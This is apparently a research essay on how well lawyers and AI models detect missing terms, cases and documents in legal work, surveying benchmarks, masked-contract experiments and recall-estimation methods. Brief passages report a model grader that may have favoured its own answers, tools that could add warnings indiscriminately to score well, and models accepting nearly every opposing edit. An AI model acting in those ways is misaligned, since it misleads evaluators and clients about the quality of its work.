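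### Dividing a contract among several agents

Commercial systems often divide a long document among several copies of a model, called agents, and combine their findings into one report. Fukui (2026), in *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, tested how this affects a review by planting 16 contradictions in four long documents, one of them a software licence agreement. In that agreement, one section capped an indemnity at 200%, while another left liability for data breaches uncapped. Each section is acceptable by itself, so a reader must see both to find the conflict.

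Ten models each reviewed the documents alone and then as five agents, with each agent responsible for different sections and unaware of the others. Nine of the models did reasonably well alone, finding 62% to 79% of the contradictions, but found 0% to 26% when five agents divided the work.

Fukui later discovered that the section names he had assigned to the agents did not match the documents. He corrected them and repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.7 on two of the documents. Working alone, the model found 70 of 80 contradictions, or 87.5%. When five agents divided the work, they found 12, or 15%.

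Fukui planted no omissions, so his results cannot show how many omissions a divided review would miss. There is nevertheless a simple reason to expect trouble. Suppose the contract D is divided into five parts, D₁ to D₅. A required term is missing from the contract only if it is missing from every part:

R \ D = (R \ D₁) ∩ (R \ D₂) ∩ … ∩ (R \ D₅)

In the earlier example, a contract should have 20 terms and has 16. An agent whose part contains three of those 16 will find 17 terms missing, and it cannot tell from that part alone which 13 are in other parts and which four the contract lacks. It may report all 17 if it has not been told that other parts exist, or report none if it has been told and treats the missing terms as covered elsewhere.

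An agent may not even have enough information to identify which terms a contract should contain. If it reads only the payment and termination clauses of Northgate's draft, it may miss that the system will hold patient records, and so have no reason to check for health-privacy terms.

A list of required terms solves much of this problem. If every agent reports which of the 20 terms its part of the contract contains, a coordinator can see that four are missing. Contradictions are harder to find this way because the coordinator also needs the wording of both clauses. Another option is to divide the list instead of the contract, as LegalOn did by running a separate check for each guideline. If each check covers the whole contract, an agent looking for a data-breach clause can correctly conclude that there isn't one.

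## Whether those who can supply a missing term also notice that it is missing

If a colleague asked Alder's lawyer how Northgate's fee should rise once the publisher had discontinued the price index, she would probably answer within a minute that the parties should switch to the most similar index still being published. But she may read the draft three times without asking herself that question.

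Supplying a term and noticing that it is missing are separate abilities, and a drafter needs both. Northgate's lawyers had to decide which subjects the contract should cover before they could decide what it should say about each. But experimenters who test drafting usually tell the drafter what to cover, and those who test gap filling usually show where the gap is. A high score on such a test is evidence that a person or model can supply terms, but it doesn't show whether they would have noticed the gap by themselves.

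### Hiding a term and asking readers what it said

The law professors Arbel and Hoffman tested how well readers can supply a missing term. They took signed contracts, hid one term in each, and invented a dispute that depended on it. Readers then predicted the hidden term, and the correct answer was the one the real parties had written. The method comes from machine learning, where developers train language models to predict hidden words.

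One of the contracts obliged Milo's Tea Company to buy all its plastic containers from a manufacturer, CKS. In the invented dispute, Milo's tells CKS that it expects to need about 110,000 extra bottles for a marketing campaign. CKS makes the bottles and stores them for several months, and Milo's then refuses to take them. Readers had the rest of the contract and chose one of four answers:

- Milo's owes nothing, because the parties did not agree to use forecasts to plan stock.
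- Milo's owes nothing, because it has to pay only for signed purchase orders.
- Milo's has to pay, because CKS relied on its projection.
- Milo's has to pay, because CKS has held the bottles for so long.

The hidden term let CKS invoice for stock held "as a result of a purchase order or forecast", so the third answer was correct. The other two disputes were about a talent agency's commission on a concert that an injured rapper cancelled, and a law firm's fee after its client settled without telling the firm.

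The readers were 465 members of the public, 77 law students, 48 lawyers and judges with a median of 18.5 years in practice, and six language models, each run 20 times. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time. The public averaged 55%, the students slightly more, and the lawyers and judges about 59%. The models averaged 88%, ranging from 70% for GLM 5.1 to 100% for Claude Opus 4.6.

The differences between the three human groups were not statistically significant, and 48 lawyers is a small sample. Still, if a reader with no legal training can fill a known gap nearly as well as an experienced lawyer, most of the lawyer's expertise probably lies elsewhere. Choosing from four printed options is also much easier than drafting. When readers also had to answer a second question about the details of the same term, 26% of the humans answered both correctly, compared with 54% of the models.

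The models had particular trouble with the bottle contract. In 84 of 120 runs they correctly answered that Milo's had to pay, but they never went on to choose the right price. In 81 of those 84 runs they picked the price listed in section 1, although the hidden term allowed CKS to charge current prices or the cost of materials and storage.

The lawyers did worse on the bottle question than the students or the public. Most of those who got it wrong thought Milo's had to pay only for signed purchase orders, which Arbel and Hoffman call a sensible guess and very likely the industry default. Although their answer was wrong, a lawyer reviewing the draft *for Milo's* would do well to ask for that term. The test measures how well readers recover what both parties agreed to, not how well they work out what one party needs, as a reviewer must.

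### Where the models' correct answers came from

Arbel and Hoffman reran the test without the contract text. The models saw only each contract's title, the dispute and the options, and were still right 68% of the time. That was 43 points better than guessing, compared with 63 points when they had the contract, so about two-thirds of their gain over guessing came from knowing what such contracts usually say.

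The effect of withholding a contract varied greatly. Withholding the law firm's fee agreement or the bottle contract did not lower the models' accuracy. Without the rapper's contract, they did barely better than chance, because that deal differed from the usual arrangement between agencies and performers.

In another version, Arbel and Hoffman rewrote each contract to favour the other side and kept the questions and options the same. The models changed some of their predictions to fit the new text, but too few, and their accuracy fell to 60%.

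Three contracts are too few to generalise from, so the test was repeated on 119 commercial contracts that companies had filed with the US securities regulator, nearly all in 2025 and 2026. The models chose the right answer 87% of the time. Memorisation is unlikely to explain this result, since companies filed 112 of the contracts after GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had finished training, and both models did as well on those as on the full set.

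Arbel and Hoffman had a model sort the 119 hidden terms by whether they followed the usual market or legal default. Accuracy was 93.6% on terms that did and 59.8% on terms that didn't. If the sorting covered every contract, those figures imply that about four in five hidden terms were conventional. A set with more unusual terms would have produced a lower average. All six models failed on the same five contracts, each of which reversed a usual rule. One was a licence that let the licensee transfer its rights to anyone without permission.

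A model that only reproduced standard wording would have scored close to zero on the unusual terms, so 59.8% is good evidence that the models also used the rest of each contract. The results are less encouraging for a reviewer, because the models were weakest on these terms, which do the most harm when omitted. A court will supply much the same term if the missing one matches the legal default, but if it departs from the default, the client may end up with the opposite of what the parties agreed.

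### What the readers already knew

Arbel and Hoffman marked where they had hidden the term. In the bottle contract, the heading "Inventory" apparently remained visible too. So every reader had the kind of marker that had raised models' scores on AbsenceBench.

The readers were also told about the dispute. Someone who learns that CKS and Milo's are fighting over unwanted bottles knows that the contract should have dealt with unwanted bottles. In a further experiment that suggests how much this helps, Arbel and Hoffman gave models 145 newly filed agreements, each with one clause hidden, and asked them to write out the clause instead of choosing from options. GPT 5.6 marked the answers against a rubric. The models scored 53% with only a description of the dispute and 61% with the contract as well, so most of what they recovered did not depend on reading the contract.

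The models also had to say which side should win. On the disputes that were hardest for them, seeing the contract raised their accuracy from 26% to 49%, which is still no better than chance.

None of the experiments required a reader to discover that a term was missing. For a judge, this is a fair way to test gap filling, because by the time a case reaches court the dispute has shown where the gap is. But Alder's lawyer reads the draft before anything has gone wrong, so nobody will tell her that the publisher has dropped the index and that the clinics and Northgate disagree about this year's fee.

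A real omission also tends to leave fewer traces than a hidden term. Another section of the rapper's contract still said that a cancellation "does not affect the right of Agency to Commission", which is a strong hint about the term that Arbel and Hoffman had removed. Drafters who had never thought about cancellation would not have written that sentence. Arbel and Hoffman recognise the problem but are unsure whether real gaps are easier or harder to fill overall than hidden ones. They may be easier because parties may leave out whatever seems obvious, but the gaps that end up in court may involve events that nobody foresaw.

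The distinction matters for Arbel and Hoffman's suggestion that a contract could name a language model whose predictions would help settle disputes about anything the contract fails to cover. Both sides would run the model before signing to see how it would fill each gap. Arbel and Hoffman expect that sophisticated parties would then leave far fewer gaps by accident, particularly if the model also suggested the contingencies to test. But thinking of the contingencies is the hard part for a reviewer, and the experiments supplied them to the model. Alder and Northgate can't infer from an 88% score at predicting what happens to unwanted bottles whether the model would have identified the missing term about the price index.

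### Drafting from a term sheet and reviewing a clause

A Japanese study comes closer to testing both abilities in the same models. *XLaw-JP-27B* (Shin, 2026) describes a small open model for Japanese law and compares it with several others on eight tasks. The two contract tasks use model contracts that the Japan Patent Office and the economy ministry published with an official commentary.

In the drafting task, a model wrote a whole contract from a term sheet, and the grader checked whether the contract implemented each row of the term sheet. In the review task, a model acted for a start-up and received a description of the deal and one clause from the other side. It had to list the risks to its client, suggest points to negotiate and rewrite the clause. The grader had three to six points from the official commentary, which the model did not see, and counted how many of them the model had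 raised.

| Model | Drafting from a term sheet | Points raised in review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.978 | 0.475 |
| XLaw-JP-27B | 0.829 | 0.240 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, on which XLaw-JP is based | 0.816 | 0.240 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.794 | 0.228 |
| LLM-jp-4.1 33B | 0.759 | 0.169 |
| Qwen3-Swallow 32B | 0.692 | 0.173 |

The two columns count different things, so they do not show that Claude Opus 5.5 is twice as good at drafting as at noticing omissions. A draft could score 1.0 by implementing every row of the term sheet, even if it omitted something important that the term sheet did not mention. The review score is the share of points that the model had to think of for itself. To compare the two abilities directly, Shin would have had to check the drafts for the commentary's points as well.

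It is also hard to say how poor a review score of 0.475 is, because no lawyer took the test. A model that reproduced the commentary would score 1.0, but a good lawyer might raise other sound points and get no credit for them. The drafting score is based on only six contracts, compared with 93 clauses for the review score.

Many of the commentary's points don't identify omissions either. For example, one clause in a trademark licence requires the licensee to get consent before using the mark on similar goods. The commentary makes three points about this clause: anyone can apply to cancel the registration if the licensee misuses the mark, the clause requires consent for that reason, and it bans conduct that would damage the brand. XLaw-JP's output included only the point about brand damage, while Opus's included all three. Making the other two points requires knowing a particular article of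 the Trademark Act and seeing why it matters here. A reviewer needs the same kind of knowledge when the consent requirement is missing altogether.

XLaw-JP's answer on the same clause did identify an apparent omission, the lack of royalty terms. But its input was only that one clause, and another clause might have covered royalties. An agent that reads only one part of a divided contract has the same limitation.

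Claude Opus 5.5 reduced the commentary to the checklist points, graded every model's answers, and was itself one of the models tested. Shin checked a sample of the points and warns that Opus may have favoured its own answers. This could have raised both of its scores, so its true review score may be below 0.475.

The table nevertheless gives some support to the idea that drafting and reviewing rely on the same expertise. The models rank in the same order on both tasks, except that the bottom two change places in review. A shared skill would explain this, but so might general capability, since more capable models tend to do better at most things.

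Shin also tried to train the review skill directly. He used a model to insert one of 26 kinds of one-sided problem, such as unlimited liability for one party, into clauses from government model contracts. He then trained on 373 reviews that identified every required point. The trained model scored 0.242 in review, compared with 0.240 for the untrained one. A larger round with 34 kinds of problem left the review score at 0.240, though it produced the best drafting score of any open model.

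Shin's explanation is that the commentary emphasises consequences specific to start-ups, such as the effect of a clause on a later sale of the company or a stock-exchange listing. The training had presumably taught the model to recognise a list of common problems, but the test measured something else. Looking up the relevant statutes also helped little, raising the untrained model's score only to 0.270. Models trained on planted omissions might likewise become very good at finding the kinds of gap the experimenters thought to create, but miss the ones that matter to a particular client.

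Even so, the study cannot fully separate supplying a missing term from noticing that it is missing. When XLaw-JP did not mention the risk of cancellation, it may have been unable to state the rule, or able to state it but failed to raise it unprompted. Asking it directly what happens if a licensee misuses a trademark would have distinguished the two, but Shin does not report doing so.

### Deciding what to raise in a negotiation

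A reviewer also has to decide which of the things she notices are worth raising. Artificial Lawyer's *Crosby Starts Contract Benchmark, Launches Agent Research Group* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the law firm Crosby and the AI company micro1 announced RedlineBench, a test of how models mark up contracts in a negotiation. It uses three simulated software deals between a start-up and larger customers. In each deal, the two sides take turns editing the contract, for four turns in all.

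Experienced attorneys played both sides and wrote criteria for the edits they considered most important. A model then took one side at a given turn, with a description of the deal and its own side's playbook. Three other models judged its edits against the attorneys' criteria, and the majority decided. micro1 gives these scores for each turn, along with the average number of edits per task:

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Edits per task |
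|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 30.3% | 55.3% | 58.5% | 58.3% | 27.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 22.6% | 54.8% | 53.7% | 58.8% | 21.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 21.9% | 50.7% | 55.7% | 52.2% | 15.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.9% | 50.0% | 51.4% | 58.8% | 10.8 |
| Attorneys | – | – | – | – | 29.5 |

On the first turn of micro1's negotiation test, the model starts with a clean document and has to find the issues itself. On later turns, the other side's edits show which clauses are in dispute. All four models did worst on the first turn, even though the attorneys agreed most about what mattered there. micro1 concludes that models respond within a negotiation better than they identify the opening issues on their own.

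That fits the distinction between noticing and supplying, but part of the improvement after the first turn has another explanation. Once the other side has made edits, some of the criteria reward a model for accepting them. The models accepted nearly every edit, including some that the attorneys had also accepted. They passed at least 80% of the criteria that called for accepting an edit, but at most half of those that called for rejecting one. A clean template has no edits to accept, so models can't earn marks this way on the first turn.

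The first-turn scores are low. Models that made more edits scored higher, so some may have lost marks by raising too few points. This is uncertain because there are only four models and the edit counts cover all four turns, not just the first. A second attorney's score against the first one's criteria would be a useful comparison, but micro1 does not report one.

RedlineBench is weaker evidence about omissions. The clauses the attorneys agreed on most include fees and limits on liability, which a contract can handle badly without omitting. One deal should test omissions more directly, because the start-up receives a general services agreement that it has to adapt for software, but micro1 combines that deal's scores for each turn with those of the other two. The models also had a playbook, which should have made the first turn easier. Since they still scored so poorly, a general playbook seems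 not to have given them enough information about which points mattered in the specific deal.

In 2025, the research group LegalBenchmarks.ai gave 13 AI tools and a group of in-house lawyers 30 drafting tasks, according to LawNext. The lawyers, who had an average of ten years' experience, produced a reliable first draft 56.7% of the time, and the best of them did so 70% of the time. The best tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so 73.3% of the time. If experienced lawyers often fall short even when told what to draft, a reviewer with a drafter's skill will also miss things.

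The study suggests that a good drafter does not always raise problems unprompted. General-purpose AI tools drafted slightly more reliably than specialised legal tools. But in the high-risk tasks, the general tools gave warnings in only 55% of their outputs, compared with 83% for the specialised tools and none for the lawyers. One task asked for a penalty clause that may have been unenforceable under New York law. The AI tools pointed this out, but the lawyers did not.

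The lawyers may well have noticed the risk but not mentioned it because the task was to write a clause. Some companies may also design their tools to add warnings to everything, and such a tool would score 100% without detecting any risk. LawNext gives no figure for unnecessary warnings.

In another task, the drafters had to combine templates, a term sheet and emails, and some details about the parties appeared only in a screenshot. The human lawyer got them all, but every AI draft had incomplete or inaccurate company details, although current models are much better at reading images. The gap arose because the AI tools could not use one of the sources, not because they lacked legal knowledge. Similarly, Northgate's lawyers could not have included the 30 June deadline without seeing the manager's email.

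Models may also have more trouble than people noticing omissions. In the medical research, models asked to score a complete note and a flawed copy ranked the flawed one lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when it contained something added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when something was missing, where chance would give 50%. Yet *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites a separate study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors. If lawyers resemble those physicians, a lawyer who knows enough to draft a missing term may usually notice that it is missing, while a model with the same knowledge may not.

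### How far models' errors overlap

A reviewer who doubts one model's ability to notice gaps can ask a second, but this helps less if both tend to miss the same gaps. Arbel and Hoffman calculated the correlation between the errors of each pair of models on the 119 masked contracts. It would be 0 if the errors were unrelated and 1 if both models always failed on the same contracts. The average was 0.54, and the pairs ranged from 0.36 to 0.75.

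If two models each have an error rate of p, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that one is wrong when the other is wrong is

p + ρ(1 − p)

With an error rate of 12.6% and a correlation of 0.54 between the two models' errors, a second model would be right on about 40% of the contracts that the first got wrong. If their errors were unrelated, it would be right on about 87% of them.

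The same correlation would greatly reduce the value of a helper in the set model. Alder's lawyer and her helper, who each lacked a quarter of the required terms, caught 3.75 of the four omissions on average when their blind spots were unrelated. With a correlation of 0.54 between their blind spots, the chance that both lists lack a given term rises from 1/16 to

(1/4)² + 0.54 × (1/4) × (3/4) ≈ 0.16

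Together they would catch about 3.3 of the four, compared with three if she worked alone. This is only an illustration, because 0.54 describes two models that are both supplying terms. Nobody appears to have measured how often models miss the same omissions.

Agreement between models is still evidence that an answer is right. All six models were right on 87 of the 119 contracts and chose the same wrong answer on two others, so they were right about 98% of the time when they were unanimous. But Arbel and Hoffman warn against treating unanimity as conclusive for unconventional terms, because the five contracts that every model got wrong all reversed a usual rule.

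*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found similar overlap on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer substantially more often than the third of the time expected by chance, and one pair of closely related models did so 97% of the time. Models from the same developer tended to overlap more, as did more accurate models. A helper from a different company is therefore the better choice, but the best models may still share many of their remaining errors.

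In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, and voting didn't cancel out the errors. At least one of the 15 models had the correct answer on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%. The best single model was right on 90.5%, though a user would have needed to know beforehand which model that was.

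Voting is a particularly poor way to look for omissions, because it discards any missing term reported by only one model. Alder's lawyer would do better to collect every gap that any of the models reports and judge each one herself. The 98.4% overstates what she could expect, since with 15 models and only a few options, at least one model will often be right by luck. She would also have to reject many terms that don't belong. But if even one of the 15 models reports that the contract doesn't cover what happens when the publisher stops publishing the price index, she will see at once that it should.

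## How anyone can tell what a memo or a document review has missed

A senior lawyer who doubts a case cited in a memo can look it up to learn whether it exists and supports the point. But if the junior lawyer missed a controlling case, meaning one that the court has to follow, she has no citation to look up. The cases the memo does cite may all be real, relevant and accurately described, so checking them will only make the memo look more reliable.

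### Invented citations and missing cases

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of how checking citations can fail to reveal missing cases. A model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the legal materials. A law firm uses a product that does its own legal research and drafts memos, and the firm's lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in those drafts. But the product leaves out a controlling case on 20% of requests, and the review procedure doesn't require anyone to search for missing cases.

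Reynolds doesn't say how often the product invents citations, so suppose 100 of 1,000 memos each contain one invented citation. The lawyers catch 99 of the 100 invented citations and none of the 200 missing cases. About 200 finished memos are still defective, and a perfect citation check would repair at most one more. At most 80% of the memos are sound, though someone who multiplied the two reassuring percentages (0.90 × 0.99) might think 89% are.

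Reynolds also points out that reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors from better systems, if those systems mostly omit cases while weaker ones mostly invent them. Suppose a firm tests its review procedure on 1,000 memos from each of two products. The weaker product makes 270 errors, all invented citations, and the lawyers catch every one. The stronger product makes 30 errors, all missing cases, and the lawyers catch none. Across both products, the lawyers catch 270 of 300 errors, or 90%. If the firm then buys the stronger product and assumes its lawyers will catch 90% of the errors, it will expect them to miss three per 1,000 memos, but they will miss all 30.

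Reynolds proposes that the firm compare every memo with a list of authorities compiled independently of the product, or require reviewers to run a defined search for newer law. Either way, someone repeats part of the research. A firm that only wants to know its error rate could do this for a sample. If it redid the research behind 50 randomly chosen memos and found that ten lacked a controlling case, it would estimate the rate at 20%, although the true rate could plausibly be from 10% to 34%. The estimate would be too low if the second researcher missed the same cases as the first.

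### How studies of legal research score missing authority

In spring 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put 202 questions to AI research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and sorted the answers into accurate, hallucinated and incomplete. In the 2024 preprint, 18% of answers from Lexis+ AI were incomplete, compared with 25% from Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and 62% from Ask Practical Law AI.

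The high rate of incomplete answers that Magesh and colleagues reported for Thomson Reuters isn't evidence of the omissions in Reynolds's example, though he treats it as a real case of them. They counted a response as incomplete if the tool declined to answer, or answered correctly without citing sources for its main points. A lawyer can see either failing immediately. They also counted partly correct answers as correct, so an answer that cited good authority but left out the controlling case could pass as accurate. If the omission made the answer wrong, they would have counted it as a hallucination.

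Some of the hallucinations seem to have begun with a missing source. Failure to find the most relevant material contributed to 47% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI, 34% from Practical Law and 20% from Westlaw. In one answer, Lexis+ AI described a Missouri ban on sleeping on state land as current law, and cited the case in which the state's supreme court had struck it down. Anyone who opened the case would have discovered the omission. Westlaw's tool sometimes gave readers less to check, because it stated rules from overruled cases without citing the cases. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software was suppressing citations to bad law, which makes the claims most likely to be false the hardest to check.

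Both companies have changed their products since then. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution with the study for that reason, but also reports that a federal appeals court had just found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel.

Vals AI scored missing authority more directly in the October 2025 legal research edition of its *VLAIR*. Law firms wrote 200 questions with reference answers and citations. Lawyers and law librarians then marked responses from four AI products and a group of lawyers without knowing who had produced them. Accuracy counted for 50% of each score, "authoritativeness" for 40% and presentation for 10%. To earn all three points for authoritativeness, a response had to include the citations in the reference answer. It earned two if its sources were valid but weaker, such as a lower court's decision on a point that a higher court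 had also decided.

The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. The specialised legal products averaged six points more than ChatGPT for authoritativeness. Vals AI doesn't report how much of the lost credit was for missing authorities and how much was for wrong or weak ones. The scale also has no obvious score for a response that cites two of the three reference cases and makes no mistakes, even if the missing case is the controlling one. The questions told participants where to search, for example in federal case law, which gave them some help in finding the right authority. According to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*, the market leaders did not take part.

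One question was how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application form for financial assistance. The reference answer was Colorado, Maryland and New York, with a note that Colorado had repealed its law effective July 2025. None of the specialised legal products identified Colorado, so none mentioned the repeal. A reviewer could have confirmed every citation to the Maryland and New York statutes without learning that a third state was missing.

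The markers could see what was missing because a law firm had already written the answer. *DLawBench* (2026) uses the same approach for facts. After a model interviews a simulated client and writes a memo, a judge model receives a list of the case's facts and reports which ones are completely absent from the memo. In the judge's instructions, the omissions are written as A \ B, similar to R \ D in the set model. But a memo gets credit for covering a fact if it discusses the related topic at all, even inaccurately.

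### When the answer key has omissions

Experts who write an answer key can miss things too. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested three AI tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether a given state's unemployment insurance law contains a given provision. The answer key came from a survey by US Department of Labor attorneys that takes a team more than six months to complete.

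| Tool | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Westlaw AI | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| STARA | 0.76 | 0.87 |

A lawyer who looked up every provision that Lexis+ AI reported would have found about seven in ten to be correct, but her check would not have shown that the tool missed 71% of the provisions in the answer key. When the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty, Lexis+ AI changed 12 of 24 answers, and its accuracy on those questions rose from 66% to 83%. Repeating a search in smaller pieces may be an easy way to find some of what it missed.

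STARA, a research tool that some of the same researchers had helped build, reported 181 provisions that were not in the key. The researchers read the statutes it cited and found that 135 of the 181 were real provisions that the government attorneys had missed, including nine in Michigan. Even careful attorneys can miss such provisions, because states describe the same idea in different words and sometimes put the important language in a definition or a cross-reference.

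After adding these provisions to the key, Afane and colleagues put STARA's recall at 89%. The true figure is probably lower. When STARA reported a provision that the attorneys had missed, somebody could check its citation, but a provision that both had missed would still be absent from the corrected key.

### Blair and Maron's lawyers

Litigation lawyers have faced this problem for decades, because a large lawsuit can involve more documents than anyone can read. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) describes a lawsuit in which the defence had almost 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, in STAIRS, an IBM system that finds documents containing words the user specifies. The dispute was over the construction of BART, the San Francisco area's rail system, and *STAIRS Redux* (Blair, 1996) puts the amount at stake at $237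 million.

The two principal defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals who knew the case turned the requests into searches and sent back what they found. The lawyers rated each document as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant, and could ask for as many further searches as they liked. Each search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that he or she was satisfied. The lawyers had said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents to defend the case.

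Blair and Maron then measured the results for 40 of the requests and used the other 11 to check their methods. On average, 79% of the documents retrieved were relevant, but the searches found only 20% of the relevant documents, with individual searches ranging from 2.8% to 78.7%.

To find what the searches had missed, the researchers looked where relevant documents were likely to be. If a successful search had required four terms, they looked at documents that contained some of the four but not all. Blair explains that a search with n terms gives 2ⁿ − 2 groups of such documents, one for each partial combination of terms, or 14 for four terms. The researchers drew random samples from these groups and had the same lawyers rate them, without telling the lawyers that the documents came from outside their search results. The 20% figure is a maximum because the researchers didn't count relevant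 documents elsewhere in the database.

The main difficulty was that nobody could predict which words the documents would use. In one search, the lawyers wanted everything about an accident. People who criticised the conduct involved wrote "accident", but those who might be to blame preferred "unfortunate situation" or "difficulty", and the minutes of one meeting opened with "We all know why we're here". In another search, a device called "trap correction" had at least four other names. The researchers traced these names from document to document for more than 40 hours and stopped only because they ran out of time.

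Adding search terms made this worse. A search that requires several terms finds a relevant document only if the searcher thinks of every term and the document contains them all. For five terms, that makes ten conditions. If each has a 70% chance of being met and they are independent, the chance of finding the document is

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028

or less than 3%. Searches with four or five required terms were not unusual, because single common words could return thousands of documents.

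More legal expertise did not clearly improve recall. When the lawyers ran five of the searches themselves, they averaged 15.2% recall, compared with 10.7% for the paralegals, but the difference was not statistically significant. Yet the lawyers could recognize useful documents when they saw them, and their ratings were almost perfectly consistent when the researchers gave them the same documents again without telling them.

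To explain why the lawyers thought they had found 75% of the relevant documents, Blair points to what the information scientist Don Swanson called the "fallacy of abundance", in which a search that turns up plenty of useful material gives the impression that little remains hidden. The database was also too large for the lawyers to remember what was in it. Blair and Maron checked whether the lawyers had mistaken precision for recall. Searches that satisfied the lawyers at the first attempt had somewhat higher precision, 85.4%, but this difference was not statistically significant either.

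Modern software can search by meaning as well as by exact words, so 20% is a poor guide to what a review would find today. In the 1980s, the prominent researcher Gerard Salton argued that such a result was typical of working systems and even rather good. He was comparing STAIRS with other systems, and his argument doesn't change the fact that the lawyers mistakenly believed they had found 75%.

### Sampling what the reviewers discarded

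Suppose a search returns 100 documents, and a lawyer reads them all and finds that 79 are relevant. She then knows the search's precision is 79%. If the search found 75% of the relevant documents in the database, there are about 105 in all and it missed 26. If it found 20%, there are 395 and it missed 316. The 100 documents she read are the same in both cases, so she has to look beyond them to tell which is true.

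The usual place to look is the discarded pile. In an elusion test, lawyers draw a random sample from the documents that a review rejected and count how many are relevant after all. Imagine a review of 100,000 documents that keeps 10,000, of which 8,000 are relevant, and discards 90,000. The lawyers sample 1,500 of the discarded documents and find 15 relevant ones, or 1%. That suggests that the whole pile contains about 900, so the estimated recall is

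8,000 / (8,000 + 900) ≈ 90%

With only 15 relevant documents in the sample, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 94%.

A low percentage of relevant documents in the discarded pile can still mean that the review missed most of them. If the review had found only 500 relevant documents and 1% of the sample was still relevant, the recall would be 500/1,400, or 36%. Even if a sample of 1,500 contained no relevant documents, there could still plausibly be about 180 in the pile.

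An elusion test relies on a random sample of the discarded documents and a reader who can recognise a relevant one. A reader who misunderstands the case in the same way as the original reviewers will discard the same documents again and report excellent recall. Blair makes the related point that researchers measure higher recall when they search less hard for what a system missed. The test also gives every document equal weight, though the one that decides the case may be among the few that were missed.

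### Planted defects and overlapping reviews

A firm can also measure recall by planting defects. If it inserts 20 known defects into a batch of documents and its reviewers find 16, they have caught 80%. If they also find 24 genuine defects, the firm can estimate that there were 24/0.8 = 30 in total and that the reviewers missed six. For a memo, the firm could remove a controlling case from a finished draft and see whether the reviewer notices.

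The calculation works only if the planted defects are as hard to find as the real ones. Planted defects may be easier to find, since other passages can still refer to a deleted term, as one did in the rapper's contract. Reviewers may also learn what kinds of defect the firm tends to plant, a risk that Shin's training experiment suggests.

The third method uses two reviewers who work separately. Suppose one finds 12 omissions, the other finds ten, and eight are on both lists. The second reviewer found eight of the first reviewer's 12, or two-thirds. If she finds two-thirds of all omissions, her ten imply a total of 15. In general, if the reviewers find n₁ and n₂ omissions and m are the same, the estimated total is

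n₁ × n₂ / m

Together these two reviewers found 14 different omissions, so probably about one is left.

In the survey of unemployment insurance laws, the government attorneys listed ten states that provide self-employment assistance, which lets unemployed people keep their benefits while they start a business. STARA correctly identified 14 states, nine from the attorneys' list and five that the attorneys had missed. The estimated total number of such states is 10 × 14 / 9, or about 15.6. The two lists together contain 15, so there may be one more state that both missed.

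That estimate assumes that the attorneys' misses were unrelated to STARA's, which is doubtful. Afane and colleagues think that the attorneys missed some provisions because of unusual wording, and that the keyword filters they used to narrow STARA's search excluded others for the same reason. Both could therefore have missed the same oddly worded statute.

Even a moderate correlation between reviewers' misses can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose a batch of contracts has 100 omissions and two reviewers each find 75. If their misses are unrelated, about 56 omissions will be on both lists, and the formula will correctly give a total of 100, with about six still to find. If their misses have a correlation of 0.54, the average that Arbel and Hoffman measured between models supplying hidden terms, about 66 omissions will be on both lists and the reviewers will have found 84 between them. The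 formula will then give a total of 85, suggesting that one omission remains when there are 16.

If reviewers agree completely, like the outsourced ones in Onit's test, their findings will produce an estimate that nothing remains to be found. The opposite error occurs when a privacy specialist and a tax specialist look for different things. Their findings overlap little, which makes the estimate too high. False alarms also inflate the estimate. Senior lawyers often disagree about what counts as a problem, so somebody has to decide which reported omissions are real before counting them.

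### Applying the methods to a contract

The documents that the BART lawyers missed were all in the database, so they are more like clauses a reader overlooks than terms a draft leaves out. Alder's lawyer could reread a random sample of pages from Northgate's draft to estimate how many clauses she had overlooked, but she wouldn't find the missing health-privacy terms that way, because they aren't on any page.

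A missing case is easier to look for than a missing term, because courts have published it and it is probably in a database. A firm could sample the search results that the memo's writer didn't use. As in the BART lawsuit, relevant items may be so rare that sampling from everything would be wasteful, and someone would first have to choose groups of cases likely to contain them.

For a contract, the nearest equivalent is the client's own papers. Suppose Alder has 3,000 emails about the booking system and its lawyer has read the 100 that mention Northgate. She could read a random 300 of the other 2,900 and look for anything the contract should reflect. If she found three such emails, she could estimate that there were about 29 among the 2,900 and decide to read the rest. The sample isn't a reliable way to find a particular fact, though. It has only about a one in ten chance of including the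 operations manager's email about 30 June.

Planting defects and comparing reviewers are easier to apply to contracts, because neither method needs a pile of discarded documents. A firm can delete terms from contracts that its experts consider complete to see whether reviewers notice, or have two people independently list what is missing. It should record results for missing standard terms separately from results for missing terms that depend on the client's facts, because a reviewer who finds 95% of deleted confidentiality clauses may still miss most of the deadlines mentioned only in emails.

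None of these methods would reliably reveal that a contract lacks a provision for a discontinued price index. An experimenter who has never thought of that event won't delete a clause about it. If neither reviewer thinks of it, the overlap between their findings will be the same as if the contract had covered it.

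## Whether a rubric or an AI grader can stand in for an expert reader

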